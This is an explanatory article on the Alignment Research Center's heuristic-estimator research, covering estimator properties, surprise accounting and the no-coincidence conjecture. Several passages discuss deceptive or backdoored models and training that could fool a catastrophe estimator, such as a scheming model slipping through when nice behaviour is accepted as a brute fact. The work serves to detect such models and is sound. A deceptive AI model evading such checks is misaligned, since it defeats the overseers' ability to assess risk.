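A partial list can produce impossible estimates. Suppose that *X*, *Y* and *Z* are always equal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that π lists the pairs (*X*, *Y*) and (*X*, *Z*) but not (*Y*, *Z*). The average of (*X* − *Y* − *Z*)² is the sum of the three variances, minus twice each of the first two covariances, plus twice the third. The algorithm therefore estimates 3 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −1, which violates respect for proofs because the average of a square is provably at least 0. Christiano and colleagues report failures of this type, and find that the version for circuits of logical operations often gives probabilities below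 0 or above 1.

Covariance propagation often gave much more sensible results than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks. Christiano and colleagues could not justify this formally, and found it easy to build circuits for which covariance propagation is worse than making no estimate. In 2022 they prioritized finding an algorithm without these faults. ARC later returned to cumulant propagation for networks with random weights, where it can test the estimates against sampling.

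### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

The properties proposed in 2022 barely specify how an estimator should combine several arguments. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) tried to fill this gap with the principle that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Similarly, a reasonable person who expects new evidence to raise their estimate should raise it now.

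Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its expected value is 4.5 and the estimate for all twenty is 90. If an argument π₁₀₁ proves that the first digit is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second digit is 4 brings it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs the estimate equals the true sum, 78. Given only π₁₀₁, there is no reason to expect the second proof to move the estimate up rather than down, so the best guess of the estimate after that proof is still 90.5.

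Christiano and colleagues expressed the principle in two ways, one using the estimator's estimates of its own output and the other using its average errors over a probability distribution *D* of similar problems.

| Property | Formula | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated estimation | G(G(*Y* \| Π) \| Π′) = G(*Y* \| Π′) | Π′ is part of Π |
| Error orthogonality | G((*Y* − G(*Y* \| Π)) × G(*X* \| Π₁) \| Π₂) = 0 | Π₁ and Π₂ are each part of Π |
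| *X*-accuracy | E_D[(*Y* − G(*Y* \| Π)) × *X*] = 0 | Π contains a suitable short set of arguments for *X* |
| Self-accuracy | E_D[(*Y* − G(*Y* \| Π′)) × G(*Y* \| Π)] = 0 | Π is part of Π′ |

The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* simplifies this rule, called iterated estimation, to G(*Y* − G(*Y* | Π) | Π) = 0, which means the estimator should estimate its own error as zero.

Error orthogonality says that the error should also be uncorrelated with any other estimate made from the same arguments. If Π is empty, the estimate of the sum of digits stays at 90, and someone who learns that the first digit is 9 can tell that 90 is probably too low. Once Π includes a proof of that digit, the estimate takes it into account and the digit no longer predicts the error. If some estimate G(*X* | Π₁) still predicted the error in the estimate of *Y*, adding a suitable multiple of it would improve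 the estimate of *Y*.

Both rules are copied from laws of conditional expectation in probability theory, but they are hard to use when searching for an estimator. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by treating expressions of the form G(*Y* | Π) as a special case and returning G(*Y* | Π′), without improving its other estimates. Even the simplest consequence of either rule concerns an expression that contains the program's own code, so it does not determine what the program should output for a simple sum or product.

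Accuracy avoids both problems because it involves no nested estimates. It requires that the error multiplied by a given predictor *X*, a quantity one can calculate for each problem, average zero over the distribution *D*. If *X* is the constant 1, the errors themselves must average zero. For example, let *Y* = 2*c*₁ + 3*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and suppose we estimate *Y* as 3*c*₂. The error is 2*c*₁, which averages zero, as does its product with the estimate, so the estimate is 1-accurate and self-accurate. But the average of 2*c*₁ × *c*₁ is 2, so the estimate is not *c*₁-accurate, and adding 2*c*₁ would improve it.

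An estimate is *X*-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of *X* cannot reduce its average squared error. This suggests combining arguments by linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of their individual estimates that has the lowest average squared error. Christiano and colleagues tested this idea on two problems.

### The product of normal variables

The first problem is to estimate the average product of *n* jointly normal variables with mean zero, given all their covariances. The exact answer is a sum over every way of dividing the variables into pairs, where each term is the product of the pairs' covariances. For four variables there are three divisions, and the answer is σ₁₂σ₃₄ + σ₁₃σ₂₄ + σ₁₄σ₂₃. For twenty there are about 655 million, and no known method computes the exact answer efficiently for large *n*.

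A heuristic argument can calculate part of the sum. For instance, it can include only the divisions that pair variables within consecutive groups of four. For twenty variables, there are 243 such divisions, and their total is the product of five short sums.

Combining two such arguments is difficult because some divisions may appear in both. Christiano and colleagues take *D* to be the distribution in which the covariances are independent standard normal draws. Suppose that each argument covers 100 divisions. If the two sets don't overlap, regression gives each partial sum a weight of 1. If they share 50 divisions, it gives each a weight of 2/3. Finding the weights therefore requires counting the shared divisions, which Christiano and colleagues proved is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical puzzle, which no known algorithm can do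 efficiently. The proof covers only weighted sums, but they conjectured that no other efficient way of combining the arguments is accurate either.

An approximate answer can often be found by drawing divisions at random from one set, measuring what fraction also belongs to the other, and using that fraction in the regression. This works well unless the partial sums are nearly the same. If both sets are enormous and differ by a single division, the method takes exponentially long. Christiano and colleagues believed that a modified regression would avoid the delay but might lose self-accuracy, and they left the question open. The barrier is serious because the problem is so simple, and the same difficulty arises in estimating the average output of any circuit that multiplies.

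### The permanent

The second problem shows a conflict between two desirable properties. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of all the products formed by choosing one entry from each row and each column. For a table with rows (3, 1) and (2, 0), it is 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. Nobody can calculate it efficiently for large tables.

Christiano and colleagues start with three heuristic estimates. The matrix-sum estimate treats the choices of rows and columns as independent and uses only the total of the entries. The row-sum estimate accounts for the fact that the entries come from different rows, and the column-sum estimate does the same for columns. For the small table, the matrix-sum estimate is 4.5, the row-sum estimate is 4 and the column-sum estimate is 2.5.

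Regression can combine the three estimates into one that is accurate over tables of random normal entries. But this combination is sometimes negative for a table with no negative entries, whose permanent cannot be negative. Returning a fixed positive number for every such table prevents this but discards the information in all three estimates.

A more natural combination starts from the matrix-sum estimate, then multiplies it by 4/4.5 to account for rows and by 2.5/4.5 to account for columns. The result is 4 × 2.5/4.5 ≈ 2.2, closer to the true value of 2 than any of the three estimates alone. Christiano and colleagues derived this formula, row estimate × column estimate ÷ matrix estimate, from a further presumption of independence. It never gives a negative answer for a table without negative entries, but it is neither 1-accurate nor self-accurate, and it is undefined when the matrix-sum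 estimate is zero and the other two are not.

Accuracy concerns whether *adding* something would improve an estimate, so it suits methods that make additive corrections but not multiplicative ones. It also depends on the choice of distribution *D*, which Christiano and colleagues considered perhaps its greatest weakness. They wanted to estimate one particular quantity from what the arguments show about it, and a typical neural network has no obvious set of similar networks to average over. They concluded that accuracy could not replace iterated estimation and error orthogonality, and they had no other property to propose that they found satisfactory.

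### Cherry-picked arguments

All of this assumes that the arguments are a fair selection. Suppose that *Y* is the sum of 1,000 terms, half of them +1 and half −1, and that the estimate for each term is 0 until someone calculates it. An argument that correctly calculates only the 500 positive terms raises the estimate of *Y* to 500, although *Y* is actually 0. The error comes from the choice of which terms to calculate.

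A person who saw only positive terms would probably become suspicious and ask why. Christiano and colleagues considered making the estimator responsible for noticing this, but the inference depends on how somebody chose the argument as well as on what the argument shows about *Y*. In 2022 they had described reasoning from how examples were chosen as inductive, like the reasoning behind random sampling, and they were looking for an estimator that does without it. In their deductive version, calculating a term changes the total only by the difference between the term's value and its earlier estimate.

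The alternative is to accept the estimate of 500 and find a way to rate the argument as poor. One possible measure is surprise accounting, which counts each calculation in an argument against it. This would not stop a misleading argument from changing the estimate, but it would help people searching for good arguments to prefer short ones that explain *Y* over long ones that just calculate parts of it.

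The 2022 paper also describes cases in which cherry-picking keeps the estimates from settling on a reasonable value in finite time. Its test on examples therefore requires resistance to misleading arguments only where a large revision would be a major surprise. The problem also matters for ARC's later plans. ARC hopes to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This training might lower the estimate by making the model safer, or by finding a model for which the estimate is wrong, so ARC wants an estimator that is "adversarially robust".

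### Which properties known algorithms satisfy

None of the methods described so far satisfies every requirement. Neyman's 2024 doctoral thesis describes another algorithm, which estimates how often a circuit of logical operations outputs 1. It lists all the constraints that linearity and respect for proofs place on the estimates, then uses linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities, to find estimates that satisfy them. The algorithm therefore has both properties, but adding an uninformative argument can change its answers.

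| Method | What it achieves | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of proven bounds | Respects proofs | Violates linearity and the presumption of independence |
| Covariance or cumulant propagation with a chosen list | Uses arguments to correct a presumption of independence | Can give negative estimates for squares |
| Linear programming for logical circuits | Linearity and respect for proofs | Irrelevant arguments can change the estimate |
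| Regression for the permanent | Accurate over random normal tables | Can be negative when the permanent cannot be |
| Multiplying corrections for the permanent | Never negative for tables without negative entries | Not accurate, and sometimes undefined |

These failures do not prove that the six properties of 2022 contradict one another. Linearity and respect for proofs are compatible, at least for logical circuits, but together they are too weak to rule out a bad estimator. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that one more formal property would rule out the unreasonable estimators. Iterated estimation and error orthogonality were their best candidates, but nobody had shown whether adding them would exclude any estimators, or whether a program could always satisfy them by treating expressions about its own output as a special case.

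ARC planned to approach the problem differently, using a method it called activation modelling. In this method, an explanation of a neural network is a probability distribution over its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. A simple version would fit a normal distribution to each layer in turn. Researchers would train a much richer model, with a loss that rewards agreement between neighbouring layers and a good explanation of the behaviour in question. This would turn the search for an argument into an optimisation problem, but ARC had neither a suitable class of models nor a suitable loss.

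ARC's later comparisons with random sampling can be made without first deciding how an estimator should combine every possible set of arguments, or what it should return when asked about its own output. On its website, ARC reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling for estimating the expected value of a random product.

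## Surprise accounting: scoring an explanation in bits

The properties ARC listed for a heuristic estimator do not determine which of two explanations of the same network is better. ARC's proposal for measuring the quality of an explanation grew out of work on proofs, which are easier to compare because each has a definite length and result.

### What a proof about a small network costs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had a single attention head, a component that sets how much weight each input receives. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs. ARC funded the project.

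The researchers then worked out how the networks did this. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as it would give a number one lower, so the largest number dominates, and the network copies it to the output. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

They used this knowledge to write 102 computer-assisted proofs of lower bounds on a network's accuracy. Each proof consists of a calculation on the network's weights and a general argument that the result never exceeds the true accuracy. The calculation is much longer than the argument, so they measured a proof's length mainly by its number of arithmetic operations.

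| Proof | How it works | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Runs all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, because success on these implies success on the related inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also replaces parts of the network with simpler approximations | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | Bounds some quantities separately, not together | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

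Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees were stronger for networks that more closely matched the researchers' description.

The guarantees weaken because a proof must allow for the worst that any unexplained part of the network could do. Suppose a simplification leaves 100 small errors, each 0.01 in size. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof that ignores the signs must allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues met this problem when they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention head separately. The actual errors were small, but the worst case was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee useless. They suspected that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't accumulate, and suggested that heuristic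 guarantees about the typical case might avoid the problem.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the proofs, reaches a similar conclusion. ARC thought the result clearly demonstrated that shorter proofs explain more, but that provable guarantees would be unworkable for large networks in the long run. It is hard to prove that something lacks structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, though treating the digits as random immediately gives that answer. Heuristic explanations rely on the same kind of default assumption, and ARC hoped to make their conclusions reliable by searching thoroughly for structure.

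### An explanation of the same kind of network

While visiting ARC, Wu produced a heuristic explanation of a very similar network, which picks the largest of ten different numbers from 1 to 64 (*max of k Heuristic Estimator*, 2024). Wu estimated the network's soft accuracy, which is the average probability it gives to the right answer.

The method takes each possible largest number in turn and follows the calculation through the network. Wu divides the distribution of every uncertain quantity into tenths and represents the quantity by the average of each tenth. To combine two quantities, Wu assumes that they are independent, calculates the result for all 100 pairs of values, and sorts the results into ten new groups. The weight on the largest number, for example, depends on the attention scores of the nine other numbers, which Wu treats as nine independent draws.

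Wu estimated a soft accuracy of 0.99992, and the true value was 0.99990. This test is easy, since anyone who knew the network was good would have guessed a number close to 1. Wu therefore made 100 worse networks by adding random noise to every weight. The estimates for these networks were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, and they fell when Wu used more than ten values per quantity.

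ARC pointed out that Wu's estimates come much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds do. The two results are not directly comparable, because Gross and colleagues used inputs of four numbers and counted right answers. Four was the longest input for which they could carry out the brute-force proof, and with ten numbers there are about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs. A proven bound also never exceeds the true accuracy, while most of the error in Wu's estimates for the noisy networks came from overestimating it, which is the dangerous kind of error when checking that a model is safe.

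### Counting the bits

ARC wanted a single number that would cover both how long an explanation is and how much it leaves unexplained. Surprise accounting measures both in bits. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation.

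The first part is the number of things that must be true of the network, for no apparent reason, for the explanation to apply. It is analogous to a proof's length. The second part depends on how likely the phenomenon would be by chance, given the explanation, and is analogous to a bound's tightness. A lower total is better.

ARC worked through the score for a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The circuit has two halves, and each feeds the same eight inputs through seven gates, with four in the first layer, two in the next and one in the last. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, and an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is. Some wires carry a NOT, which swaps TRUE and FALSE. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs, although its arrangement looks random.

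With no explanation, the output for each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs might equally well be TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

**The final gate is an OR.** Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could equally well have been an AND. If the two halves behave like independent coin tosses, an OR gate outputs TRUE three times out of four. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits, for a total of 107.25 bits.

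The NOTs follow a pattern. Each wire into a gate in the top half has a partner in the bottom half, and the two wires into the final gate form another pair, which makes 15 pairs. In the eight pairs that come from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Each pair could have matched or differed, so specifying the whole pattern takes 15 bits.

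Because of the pattern, the two halves tend to disagree. Partner inputs are always opposite, so their correlation is −1. A pair of gates of different types, one AND and one OR, also has opposite outputs, while the outputs of a same-type pair are uncorrelated on average over the two possible types. The gate types are still unknown at this stage, so each layer halves the correlation, which is −0.125 after three layers. The final gate outputs FALSE only when both halves are FALSE, which now has probability 0.25 − 0.125 × 0.25 = 0.21875. It outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits.

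The gates also follow a pattern. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Noting this for seven pairs of gates takes 7 bits. The bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half, because "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)". One half is always TRUE, so the final OR gate must output TRUE and no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total |
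|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Final OR gate, NOTs and all other gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOTs takes 15 bits to describe and reduces the remaining surprise by barely more than that, until somebody also notices the pattern of gates. An automatic search that added one observation at a time would therefore find that the pattern of NOTs hardly lowers the total surprise, even though the best explanation depends on it. This matters because ARC planned to find explanations of neural networks by gradient descent on the total surprise.

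### When to stop looking

The score needs a stopping rule, since there might always be a better explanation. ARC compares the total with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the phenomenon. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

In the example, the designer chose the top half at random, copied it, negated the copy and joined the halves with an OR gate. A circuit of this size has 15 gates that could each be AND or OR and 30 wires that could each carry a NOT, so there are 2⁴⁵ possible circuits. Only 2²² of them have this pattern, because fixing one member of each pair fixes the other. A random circuit therefore has the pattern with probability 2⁻²³, which matches the total of 23 bits.

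ARC said the construction might be accidentally redundant, and it is. In a smaller version, the top half is one gate with inputs *x* and *y*, and the bottom half is one gate with their negations. The final OR gate then outputs TRUE for every input unless both gates are ANDs. Three of the four combinations work, so noticing that the circuit avoids the fourth takes only log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits. The same reasoning applies to each of the seven pairs in the full circuit, though a later NOT can make two ORs the combination to avoid. The seven pairs therefore take 2.9 bits instead of 7, and the total falls from 23 to about 18.9. The designer had applied more optimisation than the result required. The rule works only if somebody knows how much optimisation the phenomenon needed, which is hard to determine even for 15 gates.

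For a trained network, Wu took the limit to be roughly the number of parameters, because training cannot build in more information than the weights hold. Wu's network has about 8,500 parameters, though the limit should be lower if its behaviour does not depend on their exact values. Wu did not do the full accounting but strongly suspected that the explanation exceeded the limit. It was the only heuristic explanation of a trained network that ARC presented alongside this scoring method.

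The best explanation can leave a lot of surprise. If a circuit computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to give random-looking outputs, ARC would not expect to do better than treating the output as random. If a network has memorised facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation, provided no other explanation takes fewer bits in total. The score was meant to decide such cases without anyone judging whether an explanation feels illuminating.

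### Similar scores in statistics

Statisticians already compare models in this way. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model of a dataset is the one that minimizes the combined length of the model's description and the data's description given the model. The Bayesian information criterion scores a model by how badly it fits the data, plus a penalty for each free parameter. ARC described its total as very similar to this criterion.

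When asked in the comments how the score differs from minimum description length, Jacob Hilton answered that the two share a basic idea but apply it to different problems. If the data are the 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE, minimum description length favours a much simpler circuit, such as one that outputs TRUE whatever the input. Surprise accounting instead scores explanations of why the given circuit, with all its gates, always outputs TRUE. This difference matters for safety, because a simple model that fits a network's past behaviour may not predict what the network will do next.

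### The reference class

Another reader asked why noticing the final OR gate adds only 1 bit of surprise, when specifying one of the 15 gates takes almost 4 bits. Hilton replied that the 1-bit figure came from the "somewhat arbitrary" choice to consider only AND and OR gates. The example assumes a reference class of circuits that might have existed, in which every gate is equally likely to be AND or OR and every wire has a 50% chance of having a NOT. If the gates could also have been of two other types, all equally likely, the same observation would add 2 bits. The explanation with the NOTs scores better than the one without them by less than a tenth of a bit, so a slight change in the reference class could reverse their order.

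Hilton called this arbitrariness an obstacle to formalising both heuristic explanations and the score. He said that a paper ARC was preparing also left the core issue unresolved. He wanted to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, or that use a "subjective" one with no precise probability distribution. He conceded that much of the accounting was still ambiguous or informal. In a small circuit, the ambiguity doesn't affect the main conclusion, since 23 bits is far below 107 under any reasonable choice. In a network with billions of weights, there is no obvious list of alternatives to count, and the score might depend mostly on the choice.

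### Attempts to apply the score

The circuit example starts from a fact already checked on all 256 inputs. For a real model, people would instead want to establish the fact, for instance that the model never does some bad thing. Hilton suggested starting from a claim that sampling can support, such as "the bad thing happens less than once in a million times". One would find the best explanation of that claim and use it to estimate how likely the bad thing is. In the circuit example, the best explanation of "TRUE on at least 99% of inputs" is probably still the 23-bit one, which shows that the output is TRUE on all of them. Alternatively, one could find the best explanation of the model's loss and then adjust it to concentrate on rare events.

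ARC planned to use a generic explanation with free parameters, such as a variational autoencoder (a network that learns a compressed description of its data). Gradient descent would adjust these parameters to minimise total surprise while the model was training. Training the two together would help account for how training had shaped the model, including any backdoors.

A researcher outside ARC tried to work out what this would mean for several existing methods, and found that the explanation itself could be measured in at least three ways: by the number of bits needed to write it down, by the information it gives about the network's internal values, or by the computation needed to use it. For the circuit, the first two measures agree. Knowing that a pair of gates are of different types raises the probability of their actual combination from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1 bit, and writing this down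 also takes one bit. The researcher could not prove that the two measures agree for networks with continuous internal values.

It is also unclear how to measure the other part of the score, the surprise of the outcome given the explanation, for real networks. One can add up the surprise over 256 inputs, but not over infinitely many, and the total over a sample depends on how many inputs one draws. Some methods return only a single number as their estimate, and it isn't obvious how to calculate the surprise of an outcome from that.

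The estimator can also contain information that the score doesn't count. Somebody could design an estimator that accepts a one-bit argument determining whether it runs the circuit on every input. The total surprise would then be 1 bit, even though nothing had been explained. Wu ran into a mild form of this problem and could not cleanly separate the argument from the estimator, so the max-of-k document treats the two as one object. Measuring computation would reveal the problem, but the score would no longer be just a count of bits. The outside researcher gave formulas for several methods and proposed an experiment on a max-of-k network with a backdoor, but did not report a score for any trained network.

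### Matolcsi on finding explanations

Besides objecting to anomaly detection, David Matolcsi thought ARC's plans would fail at an earlier step, the search for explanations.

Matolcsi's biggest worry was empirical regularities, facts that a model has learned from its data and that nothing inside the model explains. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of American history, so an explanation of the model has to include this pattern as a brute fact. But if "the model behaves nicely when asked to" is also allowed as a brute fact, a deceptive model will pass. Matolcsi saw no way to separate the acceptable brute facts from the unacceptable ones. In late 2024, ARC listed the same issue among its open subproblems, with the example of the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess. This regularity emerges from the rules of the game, but players learn it from experience.

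ARC chose at the time not to draw a line. A good loss function would make the search for explanations use its limited computation on whatever mattered most, a problem ARC calls capacity allocation. Matolcsi gave the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A score that rewards short explanations would favour finding the connection. The search could then use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the model where deception might be. To avoid this, the search would have to explain only what the model itself "understands", and Matolcsi doubted that this idea makes sense for a network.

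He and his colleagues had also discussed an approach that assumes a slow but trustworthy catastrophe detector. One could treat the model and the detector as a single network, explain why it rarely reports a catastrophe, and trace back which parts of the model mattered, though nobody had worked out how to do the tracing.

Any concise explanation of what happens in a world full of agents also has to refer to those agents' goals. People expect food on supermarket shelves because competent staff have the job of putting it there, even if they don't know how the staff do it. But "the system is competent and its goal is for the cameras to show a diamond" explains honest protection of the diamond and tampering with the cameras equally well. Matolcsi did not know how much of this reasoning an explanation could safely contain.

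A commenter defended the plan by comparing it with training. Gradient descent also has limited capacity, and without being told which facts to treat separately, it learns "Obama follows Barack" as its own fact while compressing many observations about falling objects into something more general. If a loss for explanations matched training closely enough, it might make the same choices, and it would then not treat deceptive behaviour as a brute fact, because training does not. Matolcsi was unconvinced because training can ignore anything that doesn't improve performance. The explanation has to cover scheming even if that doesn't improve performance, while ignoring countless other details that are equally irrelevant.

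In 2026, a researcher who had recently returned to ARC gave a different answer. ARC no longer accepted facts such as the value of a queen without explanation. It now aimed to explain everything within a purely computational system, so it should be able to calculate how much losing a queen hurts a chess program more accurately than it could by playing out games. ARC would treat only facts about an unknown source of data as empirical, and would prefer the simplest of these. For example, "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model.

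This plan mostly drops capacity allocation. ARC would learn one explanation of the whole network, roughly as long as the network's list of parameters, and an estimator would use extra computation to handle unimportant details. The researcher acknowledged that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. The plan gives a clearer criterion than ARC had in 2025, since an explanation that cannot predict the behaviour of a purely computational system has failed. The part about real data was less developed, and ARC had not yet tested it. Matolcsi said he was no longer following the work closely enough to respond.

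### Vaintrob's change of mind

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC, had a more basic objection, part of which he later withdrew. He had thought that ARC was wrongly trying to merge logic and statistics into one theory. He pointed out that DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, but that this doesn't mean some theory combining the two fields has DNA at its centre. He considered ARC's favourite examples from number theory, such as the twin primes, to be similarly accidental overlaps between logic and statistics.

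He changed his mind after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The argument that persuaded him starts with a circuit that has a property that would be astonishing in a random function, such as an output bit that is always 0. One explanation might be that the bit depends on only three inputs. Three inputs have eight possible settings, so if that part of the circuit is otherwise random, the bit is always 0 with probability 1/2⁸, or 1 in 256. That explanation is statistical, but another circuit might always output 0 because it checks a mathematical statement that is true, and then the explanation has to include the mathematics. A complete list of the reasons why circuits behave surprisingly therefore needs both proofs and statistical models.

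In Vaintrob's version, an explanation is a restricted family of circuits in which the surprising property is common. This is another way of choosing a reference class, which suggests why ARC could not treat the choice as a minor detail. He still thought ARC's results were not exciting enough to show the approach was productive. Some circuits will behave as they do for reasons that cryptography hides or that no proof can reach, and he expected heuristic arguments to be of little use against deception that relies on cryptography. He recommended focusing less on universal claims and more on particular systems with specific assumptions.

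### What became of the score

In October 2024, four months after introducing surprise accounting, ARC called it "an informal framework with many missing details". It still listed measuring the quality of explanations as a subproblem, because a search for good explanations needs something to optimise. Hilton had already said that ARC was considering other objectives for estimating rare events.

ARC no longer appears to use the score as a working objective. In Michael Winer's 2026 account of ARC's research, the plan for aligning a powerful model does not include it. Under this plan, researchers would turn structure that appears during training into advice for an estimator, then judge the estimator by its accuracy and compute use compared with random sampling.

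This advice might take a form that keeps the idea behind the score. Winer's best guess is that researchers should describe structure by compressing the network, and he draws on two measures from the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A random string has high complexity but no structure worth describing. Sophistication corrects for this by counting only the part of the description that picks out a set in which the string is typical. A network with unusual weights might then be a typical member of some special family, and methods that work for typical networks could be adapted to it.

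Winer's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the whole network, so a very short program can describe it, but that program takes an enormous time to run. Useful advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. Unlike the 2024 score, this approach considers running time as well as length. Winer called these thoughts half-baked, since ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and he wrote that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

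## The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's plans all assume that explanations exist. A trained network has a far lower loss than a random network of the same size, which is a very surprising fact about one particular set of weights. If nothing about the weights accounted for the low loss, no search could find an explanation, however good the estimator or the score. ARC thinks an explanation does exist because of a broader belief about mathematics, which it takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

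### Gowers's principle

Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asks why people are confident of things that nobody has proved. One example is that the digits of π behave as if drawn at random. Gowers argues that any bias would need a reason, and that almost every reason he can imagine would produce a bias within the first million digits. No bias has appeared in the 62.8 trillion digits that have been calculated. His claim that a bias would need a reason rests on what he calls the no-coincidence principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

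The value of e^(π√163) is a coincidence of this kind. It equals 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, which is less than a trillionth away from a whole number. This happens because it is the sum of a series that begins with two whole numbers, 640,320³ and 744, and all the later terms are tiny.

An explanation for a mathematical pattern can fall short of a proof. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic understanding of why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

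Gowers applies the principle only to sufficiently "natural" statements, since anyone can make up an arbitrary fact that is true for no reason. ARC wants a criterion that does not depend on mathematical taste. Hilton suggested counting bits, much as in surprise accounting. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen by chance, and none of them needs a reason. A coincidence needs a reason only if its probability is far below 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the number of bits it takes to specify.

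### The statement

Eric Neyman published a formal version of the conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). ARC had formulated it in 2023. A note on the forum copy describes ARC's belief in the conjecture as "at least partly load-bearing" for its belief in the whole agenda.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which different inputs to a gate always give different outputs. Each circuit turns 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits. It has the property P if no input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros. Neyman conjectures that there is a verifier V, an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, that takes a circuit and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

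1. For every circuit with property P, some π makes V accept, and the length of π is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Neyman thinks that how "random" is defined probably matters little if the circuits are deep enough to mix the bits well. He suggests, for example, *n*² layers of *n* gates. Each gate receives three of the 3*n* wires, assigned at random, and applies a randomly chosen one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

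To see how surprising P is, suppose that a random circuit shuffles all the strings of 3*n* bits at random. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, because the other 2*n* bits can be anything. Each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in *n* zeros, so on average 2ⁿ of them do. The chance that none of them does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For *n* = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and about a million of them should give such an output. The chance that none does is roughly 1 in 10^455,000. There are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of the kind Neyman describes, so one would not expect any of them to have the property by chance.

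Some circuits do have the property, such as one that flips every bit and so turns *n* final zeros into *n* final ones. The estimate is wrong here because the circuit does not behave like a random shuffle, as anyone can see by inspecting it. Neyman's conjecture amounts to the claim that every exception has some structure that can be described in a short string.

According to a comment under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC first tried simpler settings, beginning with graphs that contain far too many triangles. The principle held there, but for a relatively uninteresting reason. ARC then considered ordinary circuits that output 1 for every input. But in some natural distributions, most random circuits give the same output for every input, so this property is unsurprising. V could also ignore the advice and test the circuit on a few random inputs. This shortcut fails in the final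 version because testing a random circuit on an input that ends in *n* zeros has only about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of showing that the circuit lacks P.

### Why the verifier may make mistakes

If a circuit lacks P, some input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros. That input is short, conclusive evidence that anyone can check by running the circuit once. There is no obvious evidence of this kind for a circuit that has P. In complexity theory, NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers always have short, checkable evidence, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers do. Whether a circuit has P is a coNP question.

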